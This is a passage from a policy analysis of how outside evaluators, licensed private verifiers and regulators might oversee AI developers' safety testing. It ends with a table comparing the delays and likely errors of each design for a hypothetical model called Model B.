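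Evaluators who share an office with a team for a year may also come to see its deadlines as reasonable. Rotating them would help, and so would having someone other than the developer pay them. Even an independent evaluator can only observe and report unless the law gives somebody the power to act on the report, so this design works best alongside another.

Amodei's proposed waiting period could give such evaluators more time. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A four-week exercise would fit within that period, but not within the 14 days that Anthropic itself plans to try.

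### Licensed private verifiers

Governments short of specialists could license private organizations to judge developers' safety work. The original version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

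The bill's supporters hoped that private bodies could hire experts faster than a state and update their standards more often. But if several bodies compete for developers' business, a developer can choose the one most likely to accept its reasons. The legal defence would make this worse, because choosing a lenient verifier would also give Model B's developer legal protection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

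AB 1405, a bill by the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addresses a smaller part of the problem. It would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before certain audits and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. A public register would help a regulator notice if an auditor approved every omission it reviewed. Enrolment would not show that an auditor understood biology, so whoever hired the auditor would still have to check its qualifications.

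*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require licensed verifiers to assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under such an assessment, unlike the compliance audits that Illinois will require, a verifier could find that a framework promising only a quiz was inadequate.

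*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was also considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert government agency whose duties extend beyond a few frontier developers. A private body could probably start sooner, but an agency has less reason to worry about losing a developer's business. If verifiers are private, the regulator should at least assign them to developers and repeat some of their assessments to check their conclusions.

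### Model B under each design

Suppose the developer of Model B has run a quiz and light benchmarks, and wants to skip an expert biology exercise that would take four weeks. A reviewer needs two weeks to read the developer's reasons, and the developer won't start the exercise unless it is required to. The core includes an automated biology test but not the exercise.

| Design | Tests on Model B | Who decides | How long release waits | Likelier error |
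|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after release | Quiz and benchmarks | The developer | No wait | A dangerous model goes on sale |
| Every test compulsory | All, including the exercise | The legislature or an agency | Four weeks, plus any queue | A harmless model waits for a needless test |
| Voluntary testing | Whatever the developer and CAISI agree on | Both of them | Up to 30 days | A developer in a hurry declines the useful test |
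| Short compulsory core | Automated biology test, then reasons for omitting the exercise | An agency sets the core, the developer decides the rest | A few days | The automated test misses a danger that experts would have found |
| Prior approval of waivers | Exercise only if the reviewer refuses | An official | Two weeks if approved, six if refused | A harmless model waits |
| Refusal unless approved by a two-week deadline | Exercise if the reviewer refuses or is silent | An official, or the deadline | Two weeks if approved, otherwise six | A busy office causes needless tests |
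| Published reasons with an end date | Benchmarks now, perhaps the exercise after six months | The developer | No wait | A dangerous model stays on sale until the date |
| Random audit of one omission in five | Exercise if the lot falls on Model B | Chance | Four weeks if drawn, otherwise none | A bad reason escapes the draw |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the developer chooses, with evaluators watching | The developer | No wait | Evaluators object too late or too politely |
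| Licensed private verifier | Whatever the verifier's standard requires | The verifier | Two weeks if it accepts the reasons, six if not | A lenient verifier accepts a weak reason |
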